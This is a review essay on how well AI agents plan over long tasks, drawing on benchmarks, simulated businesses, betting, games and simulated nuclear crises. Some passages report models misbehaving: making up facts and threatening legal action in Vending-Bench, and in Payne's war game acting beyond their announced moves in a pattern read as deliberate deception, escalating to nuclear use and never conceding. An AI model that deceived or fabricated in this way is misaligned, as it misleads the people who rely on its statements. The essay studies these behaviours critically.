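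METR accepts most of this. It found in its original paper that agents did worse on messier tasks, and in later work that their results dropped substantially when people judged the whole piece of work instead of using an automatic score. For example, a program may pass its tests but be too untidy for anyone to maintain. METR also measured horizons in other fields and found similar exponential growth from very different starting levels. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by factors of a hundred or more.

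Witkin concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about whether AI will soon replace large numbers of knowledge workers. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a 16-hour horizon means AI can do any two-day job. But the conclusion is too strong if success on real work also falls as jobs get longer and rises with each new generation of models. AI companies have recently begun to publish figures that can test this.

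### Success rates inside AI companies

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents complete research tasks on their own. The first two rows of the table are the paper's figures. The last two are rough estimates calculated from those figures by drawing a curve of the type METR uses through each month's two success rates, taking 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths in the two groups.

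| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 minutes | about 2 hours 10 minutes |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 minutes | about 16 minutes |

Longer tasks are harder here too, and success rates on both groups roughly doubled or more in seven months. The implied 50% horizon doubled about every five months, close to METR's rate since 2023. But the horizon is still much shorter than on METR's tasks, where Mythos Preview had reached about 16 hours by May.

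The 80% horizon, by contrast, barely moved. By October, OpenAI's agents often succeeded at tasks they had usually failed in March, but they were barely more reliable on small ones. On METR's tasks, the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at similar rates. The difference may arise because OpenAI's researchers give their agents harder or vaguer tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. A curve fitted to two points is also unreliable, especially at 80%, which is far outside the range of the data.

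In November 2026, the technology writer Ramez Naam made a more careful calculation in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* and got a similar result. He found that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous or impossible assignments and for faulty tools. Extrapolating METR's trend to current models gives 80% horizons 33 times longer than OpenAI's and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than well-known forecasts implied.

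Part of this gap arises because METR hadn't measured those horizons, so Naam inferred them from the models' scores on a general index of ability. On METR's chart, the 80% horizon for Mythos Preview is about four hours, 15 times OpenAI's figure. Another part probably comes from timing different people. METR times newcomers, and Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the field might be as much as ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates refer to its own researchers, a job that takes them 16 minutes could take well over two hours on METR's scale. Naam is right that nobody should read METR's chart as a forecast of what an agent will do in an office next month, but his figures are weaker evidence that agents are improving slowly.

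Agents' success depends at least as much on the kind of work as on its length. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures from the same report for broader categories: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The low success rate on some software tasks is surprising because software is supposed to be the agents' strongest subject. A likely explanation is that code for a company's own systems depends on knowledge that isn't written down anywhere the agent can read.

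Agents also had trouble planning experiments and judging what was worth doing. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. An automatic test clearly shows an agent that its work is unfinished, but in much of a company's work, a colleague is the first to notice a mistake.

### Work that a program can't mark

METR's November update tested judgment more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers rated the designs. Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, yet METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" and models from a year earlier "clearly below" it. Both results are possible if a design can meet a minimum standard without being worth using. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

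Newsroom America also reports that Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist and incoming professor at UC Berkeley, welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. But he said a fuller understanding would take much more work. OpenAI similarly found that its models did worse on real jobs from its employees than on the easier, more verifiable tasks in METR's original set, and people disagree about how to interpret the difference.

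An agent with weak judgment is also worse at revising its plans. If it can't tell a weak result from a strong one, it has no reason to try another approach, however much time it has left.

Scores on tests of judgment depend partly on the graders' tastes. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends in this kind of work to remain hard to establish. There is no standard way to time how long it takes to come up with a good research question, and experts may disagree about whether an answer is good.

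*Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research group Epoch AI, found that progress sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can easily check an answer. It cautions that progress may not have sped up as much in other kinds of work. Reinforcement learning can use such checks, but it may take months to find out whether a choice of research direction was right.

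### Two very long proofs

Mathematics is the clearest case of long work in which a program can check every step. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language, and a program called a proof checker accepts each step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or earlier steps. Translating an ordinary proof into this form is slow because the translator must add everything the author left for other experts to fill in.

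Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is a whole number greater than 2. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed a proof in the 1990s that draws on several advanced areas of mathematics. In 2024, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London started a project to write a proof in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check it.

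Some proofs are even longer. The classification theorem lists every possible finite simple group. These groups are basic building blocks of symmetry, much as prime numbers are building blocks of whole numbers. The human proof runs to about 15,000 pages. A proof that long may easily contain mistakes that no reader has noticed, which is one reason to have a program check it.

Nobody has timed a person on either project, but each would surely take one person years. That doesn't give the agents a time horizon of several years in METR's sense, because a large proof divides into lemmas, smaller results that support the main one. Once someone has stated a lemma exactly, one agent can prove it while others work on other parts, and each can use the checker to find out quickly whether it has succeeded. MAKER relied on a similar division to solve its million-move puzzle. Dividing the work is much harder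 here, because thousands of definitions and lemmas have to fit together. A badly chosen definition may cause problems in distant parts of the proof, so keeping the whole proof consistent is a demanding test of carrying out a long plan.

Mathematicians have already supplied much of that plan by choosing the theorems and proving them. An agent that translates such a proof doesn't have to decide whether the theorem is true or worth proving, or whether to abandon it for a better question. METR's and OpenAI's findings suggest that models still make such decisions badly.

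Even with a perfect checker, people must judge whether the formal statement matches the theorem they intended. The checker confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement, so if a definition in that statement is subtly wrong, the agents may have proved a different theorem. The planner that sorted rings on pegs had the same problem. For a famous theorem, mathematicians can read the statement and its definitions, which are far shorter than the proof. A manager who asks an agent to make customers happier has no comparably short statement to check.

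## Acting when consequences are delayed: simulated businesses and markets

When a company sets its prices too high, the damage may take weeks to appear. By then the company has made many other decisions, any of which could be the cause. So a few business decisions can be harder to get right than a puzzle with a thousand moves.

### Judging one step at a time

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, trace many failures on long tasks to the way agents choose actions. They model a reasoning agent as one that scores each possible next action by how promising it looks now, takes the highest, and repeats. Two choices are enough for their proof that this can go badly wrong. Here is the proof with invented numbers, for a driver who has to decide whether to get the truck serviced:

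| First choice | How good it looks now | What the next step pays |
|---|---|---|
| Skip the service | 0.9 | 0 (the truck breaks down) |
| Have the service | 0.4 | 100 (the truck makes its deliveries) |

The agent skips the service and earns nothing. Since the 100 could be any number, the potential loss is unlimited. Beam search, which keeps several candidate plans at once, doesn't help in the worst case. If it keeps three plans and four other options look better than the service, it drops the service before reaching the payment. An agent that simulates one step beyond each choice finds the 100 immediately.

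Looking ahead a fixed distance only pushes the problem further away, however. For a task of *H* steps and an agent that looks *k* steps ahead, Wang and colleagues construct worlds in which the agent falls short of the best possible result by at least

*R* × ⌊(*H* − 1)/(*k* + 1)⌋,

where *R* is the largest reward that one step can bring and the brackets mean rounding down. With 100 steps and a view three steps ahead, the shortfall is at least 24 times the largest reward.

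To see whether real models behave like this, the researchers had Llama 3.1 8B answer questions by following links through a network of facts, such as from a film to its director to the director's birthplace. They planted links that looked relevant but led nowhere useful. When the agent judged one step at a time, it chose a planted link at the first step 56% of the time and recovered from its first mistake in only 5% of cases. Beam search chose planted links even more often (72%). When the researchers forced the correct first step, all the methods did equally well, so the first choice caused most of the loss in performance.

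The proposed remedy, FLARE, simulates several continuations of each option, usually three steps deep, and has a language model compare their outcomes. It uses the results to evaluate each first action, takes only the chosen action, and plans again from the new position. With FLARE, the agent took the planted link 18% of the time and recovered from 30% of first mistakes. Averaged over four models and two scaffolds, accuracy on the lowest-scoring question set rose from 59.8% to 71.8%. In the simulated household chores of ALFWorld, success rose from 61.3% to 77.8%.

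The title overstates these results. In the proof, the scores contain no information about the future, but a driver with some experience would give the service a high score from the start, and training can supply that experience. On ALFWorld, a model trained by reinforcement learning succeeded 77.4% of the time without FLARE's search, about as well as FLARE did. The tests also used Llama and GPT-4o models, whereas newer reasoning models can try out moves in their written reasoning, as Gemini 3 Pro appeared to do with its towers of blocks. The analysis does identify a real weakness in agents that judge their options short-sightedly, but it doesn't show that step-by-step reasoning itself has this weakness.

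FLARE also needs at least a rough estimate of where each action leads. In the network of facts, it can find out by following the links. Nobody can look up how customers will respond to a price, and learning from experience is slow. Suppose one advertising channel brings in 20 new customers a week on average and another brings in 25, with the usual random variation. A manager who runs both side by side needs about seven weeks before the difference is twice the size of typical chance variation. By then, a rival may have launched a better product, and the result may no longer hold.

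### A software company for 500 days

CEO-Bench, the simulated company that Chen and colleagues built at Princeton, combines all these difficulties. The agent starts with $1 million in cash and no customers. Each simulated week, it can use its 34 tools any number of times before moving time forward. Its score is the cash it holds after 500 days, and the run ends early if cash drops below zero.

Customers belong to 26 groups, some of which the agent can discover only by paying for market research. Every customer has a private budget and a private minimum quality for each price, and subscribes to a plan if

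perceived quality ≥ the quality required at that price,

provided that the price is within budget. If no plan passes this test on a billing day, the customer cancels. The agent never sees either side of the inequality. It has a database of 19 tables, with records of orders, payments, support tickets and so on, from which it has to work out what customers want.

The required quality also keeps rising, because every customer expects more when a competitor launches something. The size of the increase depends partly on chance and partly on the agent's own success, since competitors can copy between 20% and 50% of the improvements it has made for all customers. General economic conditions change too, and the agent learns about them late, from published averages. It pays for development and advertising immediately but collects subscriptions over the following months.

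Chen and colleagues ran 16 models three times each. They also wrote a fixed rule that uses no AI. The table gives the July 2026 results for the rule and eight of the models.

| System | Best result | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | $15.8 million | none in the reported run |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
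| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $71,000 | 1 of 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | $33,000 | 2 of 3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | bankrupt by day 160 | 3 of 3 |
| Grok 4.20 | bankrupt by day 59 | 3 of 3 |

Only the top three models finished any run with more money than they started with. Qwen 3.7 Max, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 never went bankrupt, but each lost more than 60% of its cash even in its best run.

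The three profitable runs had little in common. Fable 5 kept a fairly small group of customers to the end and was still revising its plans in the last weeks. Opus 4.8 signed up far more customers early on, then stopped investing and collected what revenue it could until it ran out of customers midway through the run. GPT-5.6 Sol grew even faster and had wound its customer base down to zero by day 420. The score counts only cash, so it rewards an agent for running down the company before the end, which most owners would not want.

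### What the better models did differently

Chen and colleagues compared Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with three models that always went bankrupt: Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20. They first checked whether each model had found which advertising channel worked best for which customers. Choosing channels at random would put 20% of spending into the best one. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 put a larger share into it, and the other three models put in a smaller one.

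Every week, the agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first month, when most of the companies were still in business, Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 made much smaller errors than the other agents. Some of their forecasting code was quite elaborate. On day 231, Opus 4.8 grouped its customers by plan and by how long they had been subscribed, and calculated the share of each group that had cancelled when their bill came. Among long-standing customers, 71% of those on one plan had cancelled, compared with 3% on another. It then applied these rates to the bills due the following week. The agent had written a simple world model, in LeCun's sense, as a program and fitted it to its own data.

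The stronger models also planned for several possible futures. Their notes used the word "if" more often and contained instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". Counting a word is a crude way to measure planning, but the models' spending also suggests that the stronger ones planned more. Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into improvements for particular customer groups, which competitors find harder to copy. Opus 4.8 put in 51%, Qwen 3.7 Max 25% and Grok 4.20 11%.

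With so few models, nobody can tell which of these habits caused the success. A generally more capable model would probably forecast and search the data better and write more careful notes, even if only one of these contributed to its success.

The scaffold also made a large difference. Most of the results come from a minimal scaffold that clears the agent's history every week and leaves it only a file of its own notes. When the researchers ran Fable 5 in Claude Code and GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the companies' own coding tools, both took far fewer turns per simulated day and ended with less money. Chen and colleagues suspect that the tools' built-in instructions, written for software engineering, encourage an agent to finish quickly, which would suit fixing a bug better than the open-ended work of running a company.

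### How much the ranking means

All 48 runs used the same random seed, the number that determines the simulator's chance events, so the models faced much the same market. A strategy that happened to suit that market would look better than it is. Ranking models by their best run gives luck even more influence. GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.3 million in one run but went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two, so its best run overstates how close it is to Fable 5.

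The ranking also changed between versions. On Chen and colleagues' project page from June, GPT-5.5 was one of three models with a profitable best run, but the July table has it at $33,000. According to the June page, one of Fable 5's runs stopped because of a refusal, and some requests in the other two went to Opus 4.8 instead. At least the June score for Fable 5 was therefore partly the work of another model. The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, which covered the earlier results, reported that the rule beat nearly all the models, and in the July results it beat all of them.

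The rule had two advantages over the agents. The researchers tried 24 versions of it on the same seed and reported the best, while each model had three attempts. The rule also picks advertising channels using the simulator's own table of which ones work, while the agents have to infer this from sales. Its lead of about $3 million over Fable 5 is therefore not evidence that it would win in an unfamiliar market.

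Even so, the result is informative, because the rule made more than any model while barely adapting, in a test designed to reward adaptation. It sets prices of $12, $25 and $55 at the start and never changes them. It serves one group of customers, spends $6,000 a day improving the product for them and $750 a day on advertising, and otherwise only adjusts its computing capacity and support budget to the number of users. The hard part was probably finding out which customers were worth serving, and then continuing to invest in them while the cash balance fell. In Fable 5's best run, the balance was down to about $626,000 on day 30.

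### Length or delay?

To test whether these failures came only from errors piling up over a long task, Chen and colleagues cut the simulation from 500 days to 50 and told the agents about the shorter deadline. Every model they tried still finished with less than its starting cash, so the length of the task isn't the only reason they fail. The test isn't conclusive, though, because customers pay monthly and product development takes weeks, so there may have been little profit to make in 50 days. An agent that recognized this should have spent very little.

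Changing the competitors had a clearer effect. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran the company for the full 500 days, weaker competitors generally made the task easier, and having no competitors made it much easier. The run was just as long without competitors, but customers' expectations no longer jumped with every rival launch.

Feedback comes faster in Vending-Bench, a 2025 test in which an agent runs a vending machine. He, Jain and colleagues (2026) point out in *YC-Bench* that an agent that sets a wrong price there sees sales fall the next day. The models in the original test still got stuck in loops of failure and rarely recovered, and some made up facts or threatened legal action. Newer models do much better. In Vending-Bench 2, which lasts 365 days, Fable 5 turned $500 into about $5,700 on average over five runs. Chen and colleagues observe that its balance grew steadily once it had found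 good suppliers and products, whereas in CEO-Bench the same model's cash repeatedly fell and recovered. They also criticise Vending-Bench for using a language model to play the suppliers, because an agent can win concessions from it with promises that no real supplier would believe. Some of the steady growth may come from these concessions rather than from faster feedback.

### Knowing what to do and not doing it

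YC-Bench, which He and colleagues published in April 2026, isolates one kind of hidden information, namely which clients to avoid. The agent runs a start-up for a year with $200,000 and eight employees, and earns money by completing contracts for six clients. About a third of the clients are traps. They offer good pay, but once the agent accepts a contract, the work at least triples and the deadline becomes almost impossible to meet. The agent can identify these clients only by noticing whose contracts keep failing, and it has to write this down because it sees only its last 20 turns and its own notes.

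Five of the 12 models made a profit on average across their three runs. Claude Opus 4.6 finished with $1.27 million and GLM-5 with $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 also passed $1 million. These three rarely accepted contracts from the bad clients. Half of the models accepted such contracts more often than they would have by choosing at random, and in two thirds of the runs the model wrote no note about avoiding any client. This is a basic failure to learn from results, since the models had been told that some clients were unreliable and could use one command to list every client's successes and failures.

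Some models reached the right conclusion but didn't act on it. Grok 4.20 noted that it had a month's money left and which client to avoid, but it hardly changed its behaviour and went bankrupt in two of three runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote itself a rule to take on one contract at a time, then accepted four on the next turn without inspecting them. He and colleagues call this a gap between reasoning and execution. Sonnet's failure was partly due to the instructions, which were to run several contracts at once when possible.

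The same gap appears in KellyBench, where real football results replace a simulated market. Grady, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *KellyBench*, gave agents decades of data and had them bet through the 2023–24 season of the English Premier League, which has 120 match days in this version. After each one, the agent received the results and could improve its predictions. The name comes from the Kelly criterion, a formula for how much to bet. If a winning bet pays *r* pounds of profit per pound and wins with probability *p*, the fraction of one's money to stake is

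*f* = (*rp* − (1 − *p*)) / *r*.

For an even-money bet with a 55% chance of winning, this gives 10%. If the chance is really 50%, a bettor who stakes 10% of their current money each time will have about 37% of the original amount after 100 wins and 100 losses. A small forecasting error can thus cause a large loss, but the loss builds gradually, and luck in individual bets makes the cause hard to see.

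All five models lost money on average over five runs each:

| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

The rules required at least one bet per match day but allowed bets of a penny, so an agent that bet pennies all season would have beaten all of these averages. In one run, GPT-5.4 switched to penny bets after concluding it couldn't outperform the bookmakers. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for the Kelly formula but never used it, and in one run it accidentally staked 98% of its remaining money on a single match.

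The agents also adapted poorly to change. Luton Town had just been promoted and had not played a Premier League match in the three decades of league data. In one run, GLM-5 stopped betting on Luton for this reason but kept betting on the two other promoted teams, which also had little recent data. Runs that kept updating their models and strategies lost 11% on average, compared with 70% for runs that never updated them. Several of the adaptive runs were by GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, which also managed their stakes better, so adaptation may explain only part of the difference.

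Bookmakers' odds are hard to beat and include a margin of about 5%, so losing to them doesn't by itself show poor planning. Grady and colleagues therefore asked specialists from betting funds to draw up a 52-point checklist of good practice. The best model, Opus 4.6, earned 26.5% of the points. Giving it more than 30 research papers didn't improve its results, and neither did running it in Claude Code. Three runs that received the checklist had higher returns, so the models could carry out better strategies than they came up with.

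Gemini 3.1 Pro solved more formal planning problems than the best classical planners, but it went bankrupt in two of its three runs in YC-Bench, where it took almost no notes, and lost two thirds of its money here. The formal problems were written in PDDL, which states every rule and effect, and skill at planning with that information evidently doesn't guarantee skill at discovering it.

### Learning from repeated play

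Most of these tests start each run fresh, but Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports on one that measures whether an agent improves over repeated runs. In EBR-bench, an agent plays the opening part of *Earthborne Rangers*, a fairly obscure card-based adventure game, up to 30 times in a row. It can take notes, and it is told that only the last fifth of its playthroughs count towards its score.

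In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not improve over 30 playthroughs, and all stayed far below the 20 out of 21 objectives that an expert reached. The human standard is rough because it comes from a single experienced player. The play records show that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 went wrong by losing cards too quickly. Damage in this game removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Both models lost 2.1 cards a round, compared with about 0.6 for the expert and 3.5 for random play, and they did not lose fewer with practice.

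The models also experimented too little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a deck, and the strongest decks may allow twice the score of the weakest. With four fifths of the playthroughs available for practice, a sensible player would try many of the 32 basic types, but the models used one type for between half and all of their practice. This is the short-sightedness Wang and colleagues describe, since trying an unfamiliar deck probably lowers the score now and helps only in later games.

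When Epoch AI gave the models a strategy guide, they completed 2 to 3.5 more objectives, and a later guide with more specific steps helped more. As with the betting checklist, the models could use good advice that they hadn't produced on their own.

Models can still get much better at a game from one generation to the next. According to *Benjamin Ou*, Epoch AI's page of that researcher's reports, by October 2026 leading models won more than 90% of games at the easiest setting of *Slay the Spire*, a single-player card game, and up to 20% at the hardest. Months earlier, they could barely win at all. These results compare different models, so they don't show that any one model improves with practice as it plays. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 also outscored models from a year earlier in EBR-bench, but only because they started from higher scores.

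The results for simulated businesses and betting are older. KellyBench and YC-Bench used models from the spring of 2026, and the CEO-Bench table dates from July. CEO-Bench scores were rising quickly with each new model. The best run went from $71,000 with Opus 4.7 to $2.4 million with Opus 4.8, and from $33,000 with GPT-5.5 to $11.3 million with GPT-5.6 Sol, so a newer model may well have overtaken the fixed rule by now. Higher earnings don't necessarily mean consistent results, since the two models that earned the most in July also went bankrupt in half of their six runs.

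## Strategy against other players

When a planner faces an opponent, its best action depends on both the state and what the opponent will do, and the opponent is making the same calculation. For example, a haulage firm setting its price for March has to guess its rival's price while the rival guesses the firm's. The competitors in the simulated businesses followed the simulator's rules and didn't try to predict what their rivals would do.

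### When cooperation pays

Suppose that each month both firms either keep their prices up or undercut. The table gives the firm's profit first and the rival's second.

| | Rival keeps its price | Rival undercuts |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its price | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Firm undercuts | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the firms meet only once, each earns more by undercutting, whatever its rival does. Both therefore undercut and earn 1 each, though they would have earned 3 each if neither had. Game theorists call this the prisoner's dilemma, and they call undercutting "defecting" and not undercutting "cooperating".

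Repetition changes the answer, because a rival can punish next month what the firm does now. Let δ be the chance that there is another round. Suppose the rival plays "grim trigger", which means that it cooperates until the firm defects once and then defects for good. A firm that always cooperates can expect 3 + 3δ + 3δ² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − δ). A firm that defects from the start gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, or 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when

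3 ≥ 5(1 − δ) + δ, that is, when δ ≥ 1/2.

A more forgiving rival needs a longer future to keep the firm honest. "Tit for tat" cooperates first and then copies the other side's last move, so the firm can defect, accept one bad month and defect again. That earns 5, 0, 5, 0 and so on, or 5/(1 − δ²), and cooperation beats it only when δ is above 2/3. These are the expected totals against tit for tat:

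| Chance of ending after each round | Always cooperate | Always defect | Alternate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 14 | 26.3 |
| 25% | 12 | 8 | 11.4 |
| 75% | 4 | 5.3 | 5.3 |

Against a rival that cooperates no matter what, or one that moves at random, defecting always scores higher than cooperating. A good player therefore has to work out from past moves which kind of rival it faces.

Cooperation is harder to sustain when both sides know in advance which round is last than when they are uncertain. Nobody can punish a defection in the last round, so both sides defect then. They therefore have no future cooperation to protect in the round before, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

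### Language models in evolutionary tournaments

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) used these payoffs and three ending chances in tournaments that entered language models against ten classic strategies, written as short programs. One of these, the "Bayesian" player, keeps estimating which of four simple strategies it faces and plays the best reply to the most likely one. Most tournaments started with 24 players, two of each kind, and every player met every other. The tournaments had five phases. Kinds that scored above average in one phase got more copies in the next, and the weakest died out. Before each move, a language model received the rules, the ending chance and the record of the match, and wrote a short reason for its choice.

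The models were small ones. The table shows how often the two better ones cooperated.

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

Gemini switched to defection when that was mathematically the better choice. GPT-4o mini cooperated most in the one tournament where cooperation was least rewarding, and it had been eliminated by the third phase. Gemini grew from two copies to 16.

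The abstract's description of the models as "highly competitive" somewhat overstates their results. By points per move, they finished between fourth and ninth of 12 kinds of player in all six tournaments of this type. With a 10% ending chance, the Bayesian program grew to seven copies, while GPT-4o mini reached three and Gemini stayed at two.

A seventh tournament included only Gemini, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, and the Bayesian and random players. All three models cooperated more than 92% of the time overall. After being exploited, Claude cooperated on the next move 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Gemini. Claude's forgiveness did it little harm, since it ended with five copies, compared with six for Gemini and three for GPT-4o mini.

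Payne and Alloui-Cros had Gemini 1.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku classify a tenth of the reasons that models wrote for their moves. Both classifiers had also played in some of the tournaments. In the tournament where matches had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini's reasons mentioned how soon the match might end in 146 of the 148 cases on which the classifiers agreed. In one of its rare decisions to cooperate there, Gemini miscalculated the expected length of the match as four rounds instead of 1.33. Four rounds is the expected length with a 25% chance of ending, where cooperating is worthwhile, so the wrong move followed from the miscalculation. The researchers take such mistakes as evidence that the reasoning produces the move.

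They are probably right about that move. But in the same tournament, GPT-4o mini noted the 75% chance of the game ending, then cooperated to build trust for later rounds that probably wouldn't happen. Its written reason mentions the chance of ending but doesn't take it into account. A better test would be to change the written reason and see whether the move changes, as researchers do when they change activations inside a network.

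An obvious objection is that the models' training data already covered this game. Few games have a larger literature, the payoffs were the standard ones, and Gemini praised tit for tat by name in the mistaken reason it gave. Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that memory is little help against unfamiliar opponents, some of which move partly at random, in a match of unknown length. They add that the companies' models played very differently, although all had presumably been trained on the same literature. This second point is weaker than it looks, because models could take different advice from the same literature, which recommends both tit for tat and defecting when the game is nearly over.

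Gemini applied a known rule when a number in the prompt made it appropriate. This isn't trivial, since GPT-4o mini failed to do it, but it takes much less foresight than planning because the prompt gives the number of steps to look ahead. Payne and Alloui-Cros also ran each condition only once. Unusual payoffs in an unfamiliar story would better distinguish recall from reasoning, much as random names do in planning problems.

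### Simulated nuclear crises

In a crisis between states, each side has far more than two possible moves. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead two fictional nuclear powers, loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games, totalling 329 turns.

On each turn, a model first assessed the situation and then forecast its opponent's next move. It then announced what it intended to do and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each a value, with 1,000 for all-out war, but the models saw only verbal descriptions. Both sides moved at once. The side that had escalated further gained territory, roughly in proportion to the gap, and a lead of five points ended the game. Nuclear actions carried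 a 5% to 15% risk of an accident that escalated them by one to three steps.

In 12 games the scenario set a deadline. The table leaves out the three games in which a model played itself.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 held back, lost ground and kept predicting that its opponent would hold back too. It escalated in games with a deadline, where the median of its highest action per game rose from 175, in the range of nuclear posturing, to 900, beyond the threat of a full nuclear strike.

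This makes sense in a game with a known last round. Restraint is useful only if it can help on later turns, so a side that is losing on the final turn gains nothing from it. GPT-5.2 seems to have followed this logic, but its opponents failed to apply it when predicting GPT-5.2's moves. In one game, Claude was close to outright victory on turn 11 of 12. It took GPT-5.2's earlier empty threats as a sign of weakening resolve and forecast only a demonstration. GPT-5.2 threatened a full strike and won. In another game, Gemini wrote that its opponent's bluffing might conceal a real attack, but then forecast only a threat.

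Both models extrapolated from the record when they should have accounted for what a losing side would do with one turn left. The record was usually fairly reliable. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149.

The models' written reasons matched their moves only some of the time. Claude described a limit to how far it would escalate and never went past it. But it also wrote that it might be underrating the risks of escalation, and threatened a full nuclear strike on the same turn. In long games that it gradually lost, GPT-5.2 wrote that opponents were treating its restraint as weakness, yet it stayed restrained. Payne suspects that training to please human raters made de-escalation a habit that only the prospect of certain defeat could break, though he acknowledges that nobody outside OpenAI can prove this.

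Payne's evidence of deception is also uneven. Claude's low-level actions matched its announcements 84% of the time, but 70% of its middle-level actions went further than it had announced. This looks like a player building trust when little is at stake and exploiting it when the stakes rise, and in some of its private reasoning Claude wrote that it was exceeding what it had signalled or predicted. The evidence against GPT-5.2 is weaker. According to Payne, GPT-5.2 exploited its reputation when it followed 18 turns of apparent restraint with a devastating strike. But on that last turn, GPT-5.2 announced an expanded nuclear campaign and chose exactly that, and an accident turned it into all-out war. An accident also caused its other all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. Neither side saw the other's announcement until the following turn, so announcements could shape a player's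 reputation but could not warn the opponent in time.

No model ever chose any of the eight actions that concede something, and at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. Payne finds the refusal to concede "somewhat alarming". The rules explain much of this refusal, because they award territory to whichever side escalates more, so a side that concedes loses territory. Nobody in the simulation has to live with the aftermath of a nuclear war, either. The briefings also encouraged escalation. One leader was described as "prone to dramatic gestures", and one scenario included a warning that the opportunity might not come again, a phrase that Claude repeated when explaining why it had to act.

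Payne answers that each model played both sides and kept its own style, which suggests that the differences come from the models themselves. But this doesn't show how far any of them would have escalated under rules that rewarded a settlement. The training data are another problem, because the game borrows its structure from Cold War strategists who are certainly discussed in that data. Payne suggests that this literature, which often treats tactical nuclear weapons as usable, may have influenced the models. The reversal in GPT-5.2's results is striking, but it needs repeating, because there were only 21 games and deadlines were always paired with particular scenarios.

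### Programs built for one game

Computers played strategic games well long before language models did, using different methods. Two-player poker has a strategy, called an equilibrium, that doesn't lose on average no matter who the opponent is. Programs approach it through self-play, in which they play enormous numbers of hands against themselves and, after each one, shift towards the actions that would have done better. Libratus, from Carnegie Mellon University, beat four leading professionals in 2017, and its successor Pluribus beat professionals at six-player tables in 2019. Both also searched ahead during play.

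Self-play is less dependable when success requires allies. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move simultaneously, and a program trained only against copies of itself may learn conventions that people don't share. Payne notes that programs first reached superhuman strength in versions without communication. For the full game, Meta's CICERO (2022) combined a language model trained on people's messages with a separate planning program. Much of the strategy came from the planner, which predicted what every player would do and chose the moves. The language model then wrote messages to suit those moves. In an online league, CICERO finished in the top tenth of players who had entered more than one game.

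In Kaggle's Game Arena, Google has general models play games against each other. In its first chess tournament, in August 2025, OpenAI's o3 beat Grok 4 by four games to none in the final. Kimi K2 was eliminated in the first round after repeatedly failing to find a legal move. A free chess program would have beaten all of them. In 2026 Google added poker and Werewolf, a game of bluffing in conversation. These contests rank the models against each other, which gives little indication of how close any of them comes to the best possible play.

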